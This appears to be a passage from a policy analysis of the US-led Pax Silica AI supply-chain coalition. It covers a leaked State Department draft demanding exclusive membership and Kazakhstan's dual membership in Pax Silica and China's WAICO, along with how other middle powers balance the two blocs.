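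Chatham House describes all 29 original members as countries of the Global South. That stretches the term to cover Russia, Belarus and Serbia, and makes the group sound more united than it is. The United States named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally in 2004, Brazil in 2019 and Kenya in 2024, a status that makes military cooperation and arms purchases easier. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the OECD-linked Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and Serbia hosted its summit in Belgrade in December 2024. These governments appear willing to join multiple groups, so signing in Shanghai is weak evidence that they have taken China's side.

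Ratification by one of them would be a stronger sign, because their governments now know that Washington has at least considered making countries choose sides, and most would have to defend the decision in parliament.

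## The American coalition and its draft letter

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 by signing a declaration on the supply chains that AI depends on. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Two days later, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as non-binding and as a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security (*MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025).

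The signatories want to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. They hope to rely less on vulnerable suppliers, produce more in countries they trust and invest more in one another. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute observed in January 2026 that the declaration set out shared principles but still had no mechanism for carrying them out, as quoted in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

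### Who has signed

| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, European Union |
| 2026, exact date unclear | Finland, Philippines |

The Hudson Institute (2026) lists Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth signatories. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, gave the June names, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*. Finland and the Philippines appear in SamSearch's *U.S. Department of State Welcomes New Members to Pax Silica Initiative*.

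The table has 21 names, while ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. Norway and Sweden are probably two of the other four, since the State Department lists both as priority countries for Pax Silica grants. However, that list also includes countries not known to have signed.

The totals differ partly because of Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Excluding Taiwan, which may be taking part without having signed the declaration, leaves 25, the same as ITIF's figure. Taiwan's position matters because a coalition to secure the chip supply would make little sense without Taiwanese factories.

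The United Kingdom was a founder of the coalition, and Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union had joined by the end of June. A demand for exclusive membership would therefore affect some of America's largest trading partners as well as countries like Kazakhstan. The Next Web found it striking that Reuters named no European member in its August report.

Bean reports that critics call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find its membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it better placed than similar groupings.

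### What members get

By late 2026, the State Department had announced several programmes to support the shared investment and joint projects that Reuters described, but there was little public evidence of what the programmes had delivered.

The largest is the Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. An even split among the 24 signatories other than the United States would give each about $10 million, while an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion. The public money couldn't build much on its own, but it could pay for feasibility studies or reduce the risk for private investors.

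Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. Congress seems to have approved at least some of it. The US State Department's *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 3*, a notice inviting grant applications, says the fund includes money Congress appropriated under the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which dates from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

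Another programme, the Silicon Highway, would start in Panama. Shippers would use cryptographic records to prove what a container holds and where it has been, software would rate the risk of each shipment, and customs officers would clear qualifying cargo faster. This would help honest exporters and make restricted chips harder to smuggle. The State Department opened applications on 12 August, closed them eight days later and offered up to $50 million per award. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award.

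At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, announced the Foundry School, a training programme developed with Stanford University for engineers, entrepreneurs and technology leaders from member countries, according to Kemelova. It resembles the courses China promised developing countries a month later, though it seems aimed more at industry than at officials.

Access to American technology may be worth far more than any of these programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Pax Silica with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Pax Silica instead offers trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications. As of March 2026 it had no licensing requirements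 attached, which also meant that members had no written entitlement to chips.

Coordinated export controls work through each country's own laws. If the United States bans the sale of a chipmaking machine to China and a Dutch company makes a similar one, the ban achieves little until the Dutch government also requires a licence. The Netherlands and Japan both introduced such controls in 2023 after talks with Washington, more than two years before Pax Silica existed. Agreements like these evidently don't require a coalition, though one might make them easier to reach.

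### The AI Opportunity Statement

The second document dates from the June summit. MLex describes it as a declaration under the Pax Silica initiative, but governments could sign it without signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Kazakhstan's minister signed both. The June document had 35 signatory countries and Pax Silica had 25 signatories in August, so at least ten of the 35 were outside the coalition.

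The statement is about a page long. Besides lighter regulation, the signatories want joint research on energy, minerals, workforce skills and semiconductors. They will also explore ways to jointly export "our AI stack" to partner countries. They hope private investors will pay for data centres, wider access to computing power and new AI models.

Pax Silica is mainly about who makes and supplies the physical parts of AI, whereas the statement is more about how countries regulate, finance and use AI. The statement is easier to sign because a country with no mines or chip factories can still promise light regulation and welcome investors. Reuters reported that the State Department described signing as symbolic agreement on a common purpose and a shared vision.

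The text of the statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the word "trusted" six times, to describe partnership, collaboration, ecosystems, semiconductors, connectivity and AI models, but never defines it. Governments could therefore sign in good faith with different understandings of the word. An American official might take "trusted connectivity" to rule out equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, while another government might think it could use Huawei equipment after a security review.

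The State Department published the full list of 35 names on 26 June, according to MLex, though The Next Web wrote in August that nobody outside Washington could say whom the United States was asking to choose until the names surfaced. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, from Middle East AI News, reports that the list includes those three Gulf states, which all do a great deal of business with both the United States and China.

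### What the draft letter demands

In the draft, addressed to the 35 signatories, State Department officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription", and that a country could not combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They argued that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately".

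News reports often mix these passages with what the unnamed US official told Reuters. The table separates them, based on reports in The Next Web and the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026).

| Claim | Origin |
|---|---|
| Signing Pax Silica is a commitment | The draft |
| A signatory cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations | The draft |
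| Officials wrote the letter to make clear that "you can't have it both ways" | The unnamed official |
| A country that joins an initiative China designed to advance a rival vision is hard to see as a trusted partner | The unnamed official |
| The United States will exclude countries that join China's framework | Reuters' summary of the draft and the official's remarks |

The link to China comes from the official and Reuters, and is very probably correct, because Kazakhstan had just joined both groupings and Reuters reported that this alarmed Washington. But the vague wording would let American officials decide later which initiatives count. It would also let a government comply without publicly rejecting China.

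The threat of exclusion is also less explicit in the quoted passages than in the headlines. Calling two memberships incompatible implies that a country will lose one, but the quotations include no deadline, removal procedure or list of benefits the country would lose. The full draft may include some of these.

A government that wanted to keep both memberships could get around the wording in several ways. It could argue that WAICO does not duplicate Pax Silica, because WAICO mostly offers training and Pax Silica deals with supply chains. It could accept that they overlap but deny that their expectations conflict. Or it could point out that it has only signed the WAICO agreement and is not yet a member, since the organization was still in preparation in November.

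The choice of recipients is also a bit odd. The letter is about what signing the Pax Silica Declaration means, but at least ten of the countries it is addressed to had apparently not signed it. Warning those countries about the new condition before they join would be much easier to defend than changing the terms for countries that had already joined.

### What became of the letter

By early December 2026, it was not publicly known whether the State Department had sent the letter, softened it or dropped it. No government had publicly acknowledged receiving it, and there was no public sign that Pax Silica had excluded anyone.

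The coalition took its next major step on 15 November, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration at a retreat hosted by Helberg. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, advanced AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

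The new declaration aims to keep technology from unauthorized buyers and users. According to Bureaucracy Times, it also addresses economic coercion and what its signatories regard as unfair trade practices and, like the draft letter, doesn't name China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Neither outlet mentions a rule against joining other initiatives.

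None of the ten is among WAICO's 37 named signatories. Kazakhstan's absence from the ten is much better explained by the date it joined than by the letter's demand being put into practice. The State Department called the event a Founders Retreat, and the ten are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which all joined by February. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union did not sign either, and none of them has joined WAICO.

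The retreat suggests how the United States could get much of what the letter demands without expelling anyone. It could share sensitive information and the best projects with an inner group, while the other members kept their titles and received less. Nobody has announced such a policy, but it would avoid a public fight with a country whose minerals the coalition wants.

China's reaction to the San Francisco Declaration in November is weak evidence that the United States had not sent the letter widely. Science and Technology Daily attacked the declaration as bloc politics on 24 November and did not mention the letter. If dozens of governments had received an ultimatum by then, some would probably have told Beijing, and a Chinese state newspaper would have had good reason to cite it.

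### The American case for making countries choose

Helberg made the broader argument when India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, saying that global supply chains had become far too concentrated and that the signatories were rejecting "weaponized dependency" and blackmail, according to The Tribune. He was probably thinking mainly of China's control of critical minerals. If one country can cut off an essential material, its customers have a common interest in paying for other sources, even at higher prices.

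Cooperation of this kind needs some trust, because to find the weak points in a supply chain, governments have to tell one another which factories depend on a single supplier, how large their stockpiles are and which companies might fail. China could use the same information to work out where a restriction would hurt most. A government that shared it with China, or that Chinese spies had penetrated, could seriously harm the others.

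Investment raises a similar problem. Suppose members jointly pay for a refinery to get gallium from outside China. If the host government later sells the refinery to a Chinese company or promises most of the output to Chinese buyers, the members will be as dependent on China as before. They would want some assurance about the host's long-term plans before investing.

Export controls work only as well as the least strict member country enforces them. If Chinese buyers can buy chips from resellers in that country, companies in stricter countries lose sales while China still gets the chips, and those companies will press their governments to relax the rules.

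The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can happen when a group of this kind includes a country with opposing interests. It is a non-binding group of 42 states, including Russia, that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology by consensus. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it blocked many updates to the control lists, and the United States and its partners introduced new controls on semiconductor and quantum technology outside the group.

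Another, less technical reason to want exclusive membership is that countries that can get both American investment and Chinese training have little reason to put American requests first. A September report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that many middle powers were joining everything instead of choosing sides on AI regulation, according to Science and Technology Daily. The slogan in the draft letter could be read as a reply to this behaviour, though officials wrote it before the report appeared.

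### Can a non-binding declaration require loyalty?

The United States faces few legal obstacles to trying. Governments in an informal group can decide whom they work with, and many such groups have conditions for membership. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, expects new members to have effective export controls. A country that the United States shut out of Pax Silica would have no treaty right to invoke.

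But the same informality makes the condition hard to enforce. The United States can withhold its own grants, loans and briefings, but it can't make Japan cancel an investment in Kazakhstan or stop Germany from buying Kazakh minerals. The published accounts describe no procedure for expelling a member, so Washington would need the other signatories to agree to an expulsion or at least go along with it. Some would worry about setting a precedent that could later apply to their own dealings with China.

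The condition would also be new. The State Department's original release called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" and said it was "not about isolating others", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. Governments that signed on those terms could fairly complain that Washington had changed them. An American official could reasonably reply that refusing to share secrets with a competitor's partners is different from isolating the competitor, but that argument is weaker for a ban on attending another organization's training courses.

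The State Department's grants also make the threat less convincing. Its 2026 grant notice lists 21 priority countries and economies for Pax Silica assistance, and three of them, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July. Indonesia and Vietnam are not among the known signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, so the department was apparently willing to fund countries outside the coalition to strengthen its supply chains. If the department wrote the notice before July, it may not have known that these countries would sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, but it would now have to choose between enforcing the letter's principle and keeping them in its plans.

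Pressure can also damage the trust that the letter is meant to protect. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued on X that the world was watching one side turn supply chains into weapons while the other promoted open technology, according to The Next Web. That contrast is too flattering to China, which has restricted mineral exports and is considering limits on foreign access to its models. Ma made a stronger point when she added that alliances aren't permanent and incentives change. A government that stays in Pax Silica only because it fears punishment will probably look for other suppliers, and it may cooperate no more than it has to in the meantime.

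The United States tried something similar in 2015, when the Obama administration urged its allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China was setting up. Britain joined anyway that March, and Germany, Australia and South Korea soon followed. Of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, all except the United States and Japan now belong to the bank. Washington evidently still treats those eight as trusted partners on AI despite their membership.

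That precedent is imperfect. The Obama administration did not threaten to exclude the bank's members from anything comparable to Pax Silica, a development bank handles less sensitive technology, and China was much less of a rival to the United States in 2015. Still, the letter would need to explain why joining WAICO is more dangerous than joining the bank.

### Does joining WAICO conflict with Pax Silica?

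The written terms of the two memberships seem compatible. WAICO is not known to require exclusive membership, and SESEC's summary of the WAICO agreement includes no duty to buy Chinese technology or share information with China. The two American texts are non-binding, so a country could not easily violate them by sending officials to a course in Shanghai.

WAICO's aim of a non-discriminatory environment for AI is in some tension with the export controls that Pax Silica encourages. A country could find it awkward to endorse both if WAICO's Council adopted a resolution against such controls. But many governments already call for free trade while restricting sensitive exports, and a vague aim in a treaty that has not yet taken effect is unlikely to change their export controls.

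The projects that WAICO arranges could cause a more practical conflict. Suppose its matching platform helped a member country install Chinese equipment in a national data centre, and the government then wanted to add American chips. American officials would reasonably ask who maintained the equipment and whether Chinese engineers could get access to the chips. They could set conditions for that data centre, as American export licences often do, which would be much more targeted than excluding the whole country.

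A useful comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, from which the United States removed Turkey in 2019 because Turkey had bought S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. American officials feared that the S-400's radar, operating near the aircraft, would help Russia learn how to detect it. They could explain how information would leak, whether or not the decision was wise. When discussing WAICO, the unnamed official described a loss of credibility but no such mechanism.

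WAICO membership is also a poor way to identify risky partners. Chinese companies can rent computing power, buy stakes in mines or recruit engineers in countries that never joined. Singapore and the UAE are not members, but both do extensive business with China. A small member with no data centres or mineral exports could pose almost no risk. If the aim is to protect secrets and chips, it would be better to check who owns the projects, how well each government enforces its export rules and who can enter the projects' buildings.

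The case for exclusive membership is stronger if the aim is political. China benefits when American partners join WAICO because their membership makes it look less like a club of China's friends. Discouraging them from joining would limit that benefit even if WAICO's meetings were harmless. But the letter would then be mostly about prestige, and governments would be right to ask why they should give up free training for that.

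### China's replies

On 19 August, Lin Jian of China's foreign ministry replied that each country could choose partners to suit its "national conditions and development needs", according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). This argument is attractive to smaller governments because it requires nothing of them, and they can follow China's advice while continuing to work with the United States.

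Lin's principle that each country may choose its partners doesn't answer the American argument, because it also allows the members of Pax Silica to withhold secrets from governments that are close to China. The principle would be a better objection if the United States punished a country in unrelated areas, such as trade or military aid, but the quoted parts of the draft contain no such threat.

The ministry used similar language about the San Francisco Declaration in November. It called AI a common asset of humanity and opposed drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive blocs, according to Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper added that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of an important market.

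Global Times had published a harsher response on 16 August, three days before Lin spoke. In it, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said the letter showed Washington's anxiety about competition with China. He accused the United States of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two, and warned that rival camps would end up with separate AI standards and applications. He predicted that the effort would fail, saying no country wants a chip industry run entirely on American terms.

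Li is probably right that few governments want that, but this is a weak reason to predict failure. Many of them want American chips badly enough to accept terms they dislike, and Pax Silica gained at least nine signatories in June. Global Times quoted nobody who defended the letter. That is normal for the newspaper, but it makes the article a better guide to China's message than to opinion in other countries.

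Hu Qimu of the Digital-Real Economies Integration Forum 50, a Chinese industry forum, told Qi and Yin that American companies invest heavily in algorithms but need factories and other real businesses to make money from them, and that China has a great many such businesses. He therefore expected a supply chain without China to be expensive and hard to build.

The newspaper's best evidence for this concerned Apple. Qi and Yin cite Wall Street Journal reports that Apple was testing memory chips from two Chinese companies, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, because data centres had bought up so much of the world's supply. Apple might use the chips in devices sold in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the administration did not want Apple to buy them. If one of America's largest companies is considering Chinese parts during a shortage, poorer countries will find it even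 harder to do without them.

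## Kazakhstan and other countries between the two

Kazakhstan joined the American and Chinese groupings three weeks apart. On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who runs the country's AI ministry, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. Kazakhstan was the first country in its region to do so, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 16 July it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

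Kazakhstan was open about its membership of WAICO. President Tokayev went to Shanghai, and Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how he sat beside Xi, opened his speech in Mandarin and spoke before Guterres and two prime ministers. He also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, the Kazakh capital, as the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk reported in *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026). Four weeks later, Reuters named Kazakhstan as the only country known to be in both the American and Chinese groupings.

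### A policy older than AI

Kazakh officials call their foreign policy "multi-vector". They keep up useful relations with Russia, China and the West and try not to depend on any one of them. This is largely because Kazakhstan is landlocked and has long borders with both Russia and China.

In 2021, the Carnegie Endowment described Kazakhstan's bargain with Russia, China and the United States. Russia supplied arms, China had opened its market to Kazakh farmers, and the United States kept cooperating despite Kazakhstan's problems with democracy and human rights. In return, each power kept inviting Kazakhstan to take its side, Russia most actively. Astana therefore has long experience of putting off such requests, though less of putting off Washington's.

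Some of Kazakhstan's commitments have also required little of it. *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov, 2026) mentions two other US-backed initiatives that the country has embraced under Trump, the Abraham Accords and the Board of Peace. Under the accords, mostly Arab states established relations with Israel. Kazakhstan had had such relations since 1992, so joining the accords pleased Washington without changing much. It may have expected Pax Silica and WAICO to work the same way.

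This policy is harder to apply to AI because American and Chinese companies both want to build Kazakhstan's data centres and supply its models and equipment, whereas Russia's arms sales to Kazakhstan did not compete with China's purchases of its wheat.

### What Kazakhstan brings

According to Kemelova, Jacob Helberg welcomed Kazakhstan to Pax Silica for its critical minerals and its position on the Middle Corridor, a trade route to Europe that crosses the Caspian Sea and bypasses Russia. The figures below come from Alimzhanov and from The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

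| Material | What Kazakhstan has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | About 40% of the world's mined output in 2025 | In production |
| Titanium | About a fifth of the world's aerospace market, according to officials | In production |
| Beryllium, tantalum, niobium | A plant that makes products from all three | In production |
| Gallium | A plant for 15 tonnes a year, with a long-term supply agreement with Mitsubishi | Planned |
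| Tungsten | A US-supported project to mine and refine the metal | Planned |
| Rare earths, lithium | Substantial reserves | Little output so far |

Uranium is by far the strongest item, but it goes into power stations, not chips. It matters for AI because data centres need a great deal of electricity. Kazakhstan sold uranium to the United States long before Pax Silica existed. In 2025 Kazakh material made up 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, second only to Canadian material. Neither side has suggested that this trade depends on membership.

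The coalition was mainly meant to find new sources of the materials that China dominates, and Kazakhstan's contribution is still mostly a promise. Fifteen tonnes of gallium would be around 2% of world output, a small share but a useful one because China produces nearly all the rest. Kazakhstan's gallium is not yet available to buy.

Much of the minerals work also has its own legal basis, a memorandum on critical minerals that Kazakhstan and the United States signed after Tokayev visited Washington in November 2025. It provides for processing plants in Kazakhstan, technology transfer and better access to the American market, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakh Foreign Minister Participates in the Critical Minerals Ministerial*. The memorandum could continue even if the United States removed Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, so Kazakhstan has less reason to fear exclusion and the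 United States would lose less by excluding it.

### What it wants in return

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its governments have tried for decades to diversify the economy. Bitabar writes that the government now wants AI to make the state and economy work better and to become an export industry. Tokayev created an AI ministry in September 2025, an AI law took effect in January 2026, and in June the government adopted a digital strategy that runs to 2029.

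Kazakhstan can't supply most of the technology for this itself, most importantly the chips, which come from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because it had to wait for an American export licence. Washington could therefore put pressure on Kazakhstan well before the draft letter, and it can still do so by approving licences slowly.

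Kazakhstan's plans would make it much more dependent on those licences. In June the AI ministry and Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company, signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. They want to build a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with large power stations. Madiyev expects the site to run 100,000 Nvidia chips at a cost of $10 billion, and plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. At two to three kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be enough for roughly 60,000 to 90,000 chips.

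American companies supply more than hardware. Kazakh and Emirati developers built the two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on open weights from Meta. Kazakhstan therefore doesn't fit the usual picture very well, in which the United States offers closed models and China open ones. Google Cloud has also agreed to run a node in Astana, and Madiyev announced plans for courses with Stanford University.

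An analyst quoted by The Times of Central Asia in August expected problems because "the American side is moving away from open source". If American developers stop publishing their models' weights, Kazakhstan's next models will probably have to use Chinese weights.

China already offers a lot of money and equipment. Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 commercial agreements during Tokayev's July visit, with a stated value of over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Some of the projects involved Huawei, and others concerned robotics and AI for the car industry. Companies often spend much less than the totals governments announce on such visits.

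The July agreements also covered the Data Center Valley in Ekibastuz, so Kazakhstan was negotiating with Chinese companies about the same development where it hopes to install American chips. It could perhaps keep the Chinese companies and the American chips in separate buildings, with separate networks and staff. But an American licensing official would have good reason to ask about the Chinese companies' involvement, whether or not Kazakhstan belonged to WAICO.

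Engineers from Kazakhstan's national space company also recently took a course in China on using AI with satellite data to improve disaster warnings, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The two countries are also working on DeepBas, a project to build specialized models for managing water, which is scarce in much of Central Asia. All of this went ahead while WAICO was still in preparation, so Kazakhstan evidently did not need the organization to cooperate with China.

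WAICO's main attraction may therefore be influence. In Shanghai, Tokayev said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica after others had written the group's declaration. It was in WAICO from the start, so it could help shape the organization, especially if the first meeting took place in Astana.

### How Kazakhstan responded to the leak

The Kazakh government did not respond at first. Eurasianet noted on 26 August that officials had not commented on the two memberships. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported that neither government had said anything by 7 September. Silence was sensible because Washington might never send the letter, and any public answer would have annoyed one of the two powers.

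Kazakhstan continued to cooperate with China. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform that would analyse scientific literature, test hypotheses and plan experiments. Eurasianet took this as a sign that Kazakhstan was reluctant to comply. But academies usually prepare such agreements over months, so the timing may be weak evidence of that.

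Tokayev came closer to a reply around the end of August, in an interview with the Chinese state news agency Xinhua before a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. He said AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". He also called WAICO a significant step and described Kazakhstan's approach as in line with China's. He did not mention the letter, and The Times of Central Asia found no established link between it and his remarks. Given the outlet and the timing, he would probably have said something similar without the letter.

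American officials may have raised the matter in person. Azattyq Asia cites a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August. He reportedly expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. If the report is right, the State Department had begun to press the argument privately without sending the letter. The account rests on a single local outlet, and it is unclear how Kazakhstan responded.

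Independent analysts mostly expected Kazakhstan to keep both memberships for as long as it could. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, who runs a Washington consultancy and follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both was not a mistake, but that Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a red line. He thought Kazakhstan might negotiate and that American pressure could easily backfire.

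Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, also thought Kazakhstan was unlikely to stop working with China on AI, and said much depended on how far Washington would go (Haidar, 2026, *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*). In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the American political scientist Ian Bremmer called Pax Silica good and overdue, but doubted that the United States should tie it to a choice between itself and China. He said that many governments already worry about depending on America and that Trump's policies might not last.

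The American projects continued too. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom and two partners, including Firebird's Kazakh company, signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. Bitabar reported later that month that construction had begun in Ekibastuz. Companies rarely start building for American chips if they expect the US government to refuse the licences, so Firebird at least seems to have thought the dispute was manageable.

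Kazakhstan had not announced by September that it was reconsidering either membership. There was no public sign by early December that it had ratified the WAICO agreement, which China and Russia had both ratified in November. The delay may just reflect the usual pace of government, but it means Kazakhstan can still tell Washington that WAICO does not bind it.

### The argument over compatibility

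The Kazakh government's published summary of the WAICO agreement gives some support to the argument that the two groupings serve different purposes. The summary describes WAICO's purpose as civilian cooperation. According to The Times of Central Asia, it includes no commitments on sharing data, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology.

Helberg drew a distinction that helps this case at the Hudson Institute in January 2026. Asked about countries such as Kazakhstan that are close to China, he replied that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and contrasted minerals with semiconductor manufacturing. A titanium plant has few secrets that would interest China, which already has a large titanium industry. Nearly all of Kazakhstan's established strengths are of this less sensitive kind. But Helberg said this six months before WAICO existed, and he also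 called for strict standards and a policy of "trust but verify".

The roles of Pax Silica and WAICO partly overlap. Pax Silica has its own training programme, and WAICO's mandate covers technical standards, so both could advise the same ministry on how to build a data centre. Kazakhstan's ambitions are also becoming more sensitive. It would be easy to accommodate if it only sold uranium, but it wants 100,000 advanced chips and has to show that it can protect them.

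Azattyq Asia describes the American worry as one of strategic trust, since the companies that build a country's AI infrastructure may determine which technological system it uses later. Tokayev has made this worry harder to dismiss. He praised WAICO's potential to lead the world on AI, offered to host it and said his views matched China's, when he could have presented it as a source of training courses. An American official could reasonably conclude that Kazakhstan's membership was partly a political choice.

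Still, leaving WAICO would do little to make American chips safer. Huawei's contracts would remain, and chips could still be diverted to Russia. Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross their long border without ordinary customs checks. After 2022, traders used this route to get Western electronics past the sanctions on Russia. Kazakhstan has since tightened its law on goods with military uses and introduced an electronic system to track them.

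The two memberships therefore look compatible for mining and processing, and could be compatible for data centres if Kazakhstan accepts strict conditions. The United States also has a reason to accept this arrangement. Pushing Kazakhstan out could weaken the effort to find minerals outside China, according to a report cited in IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. AI chips also need replacing every few years, according to the same report. If Washington allowed the first shipment and later became unhappy, it could still refuse the next one.

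### Does any other country appear on both lists?

Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to have joined WAICO when Bitabar wrote on 22 October. Italy, which joined Pax Silica in July, is not in WAICO.

The answer is less certain for the AI Opportunity Statement. None of its three known Gulf signatories (Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) is among WAICO's 37 named members, but one of the other governments that signed the statement without joining Pax Silica could also have signed the WAICO agreement. News reports could have missed such a country because they have mostly compared the members of Pax Silica and WAICO.

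No such country had attracted public attention by early December, although American officials had an obvious reason to mention one. A second overlap is therefore possible but fairly unlikely. The letter's demand would also have a weaker basis in that case, because it concerns the duties of countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

Turkmenistan's membership in WAICO is unclear. The Times of Central Asia counted it among the founding participants in September, but it is not among the 29 countries on SESEC's list of July signatories. The newspaper may have made a mistake, or Turkmenistan could be the unidentified 38th signatory, which would put all five Central Asian states in WAICO. Kazakhstan would still be the only one of the five that is also in Pax Silica.

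### Uzbekistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Most countries that want technology from both powers have not joined both groupings. The three below have each joined one and kept doing business with the other side.

| Country | Member of | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | WAICO | Wants advanced chips and models | Wants cheaper open models |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Chips and cloud companies for its data centres | Customers for its data centres |
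| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica | Chips and investment | Open models to build on |

**Uzbekistan** has been the most direct about its reasons. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies offer cutting-edge chips and models, while China offers open models that are much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, according to Eurasianet. He spoke ten days after the Reuters report. Eurasianet read his remarks as a veiled plea to Washington.

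Khodjaev's division is practical because an open Chinese model can run on an American chip. A ministry in Tashkent could download one and install it on Nvidia hardware without paying any developer for the model. Uzbekistan isn't known to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so the United States has no membership to revoke and could only withhold future chips and investment. Uzbekistan might join the coalition later, but a strict version of the letter's rule would require it to leave WAICO first.

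**Malaysia** relies on both powers for its data centre business. Johor state, next to Singapore, has become one of Asia's main data centre locations. American companies such as Microsoft have invested there, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance are among the customers. The Chinese customers can legally use American chips there, which has worried American officials for years.

Malaysia has tried to reassure the United States while keeping its business with China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The government evidently understood that this could endanger its supply from Nvidia. In July it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. It still signed the WAICO agreement a year later, presumably because it thought joining an organization was much less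 risky than installing Huawei's chips.

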